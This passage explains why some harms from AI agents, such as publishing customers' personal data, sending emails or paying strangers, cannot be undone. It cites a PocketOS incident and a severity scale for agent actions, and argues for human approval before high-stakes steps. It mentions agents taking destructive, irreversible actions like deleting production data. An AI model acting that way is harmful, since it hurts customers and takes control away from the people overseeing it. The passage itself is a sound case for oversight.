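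Some harms can't be undone even with perfect backups. If an agent publishes customers' personal data, the company can take down the page but can't recall the copies. A leaked password is easier to deal with because the company can replace it, though replacing it doesn't undo what someone has already done with it. Sent emails stay in recipients' inboxes, and payments to strangers may never come back. PocketOS got its data back, but too late for the customers already at rental counters.

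On Anthropic's severity scale for agents' actions, deleting rows from a production database scores 7 out of 10, while leaking a company's entire source code scores 10 because the harm is company-wide and irreversible. A company can accept automatic approval for many changes that it has practised reversing, but it should require a person's approval before an agent releases personal data, pays someone new or writes to all the company's customers.
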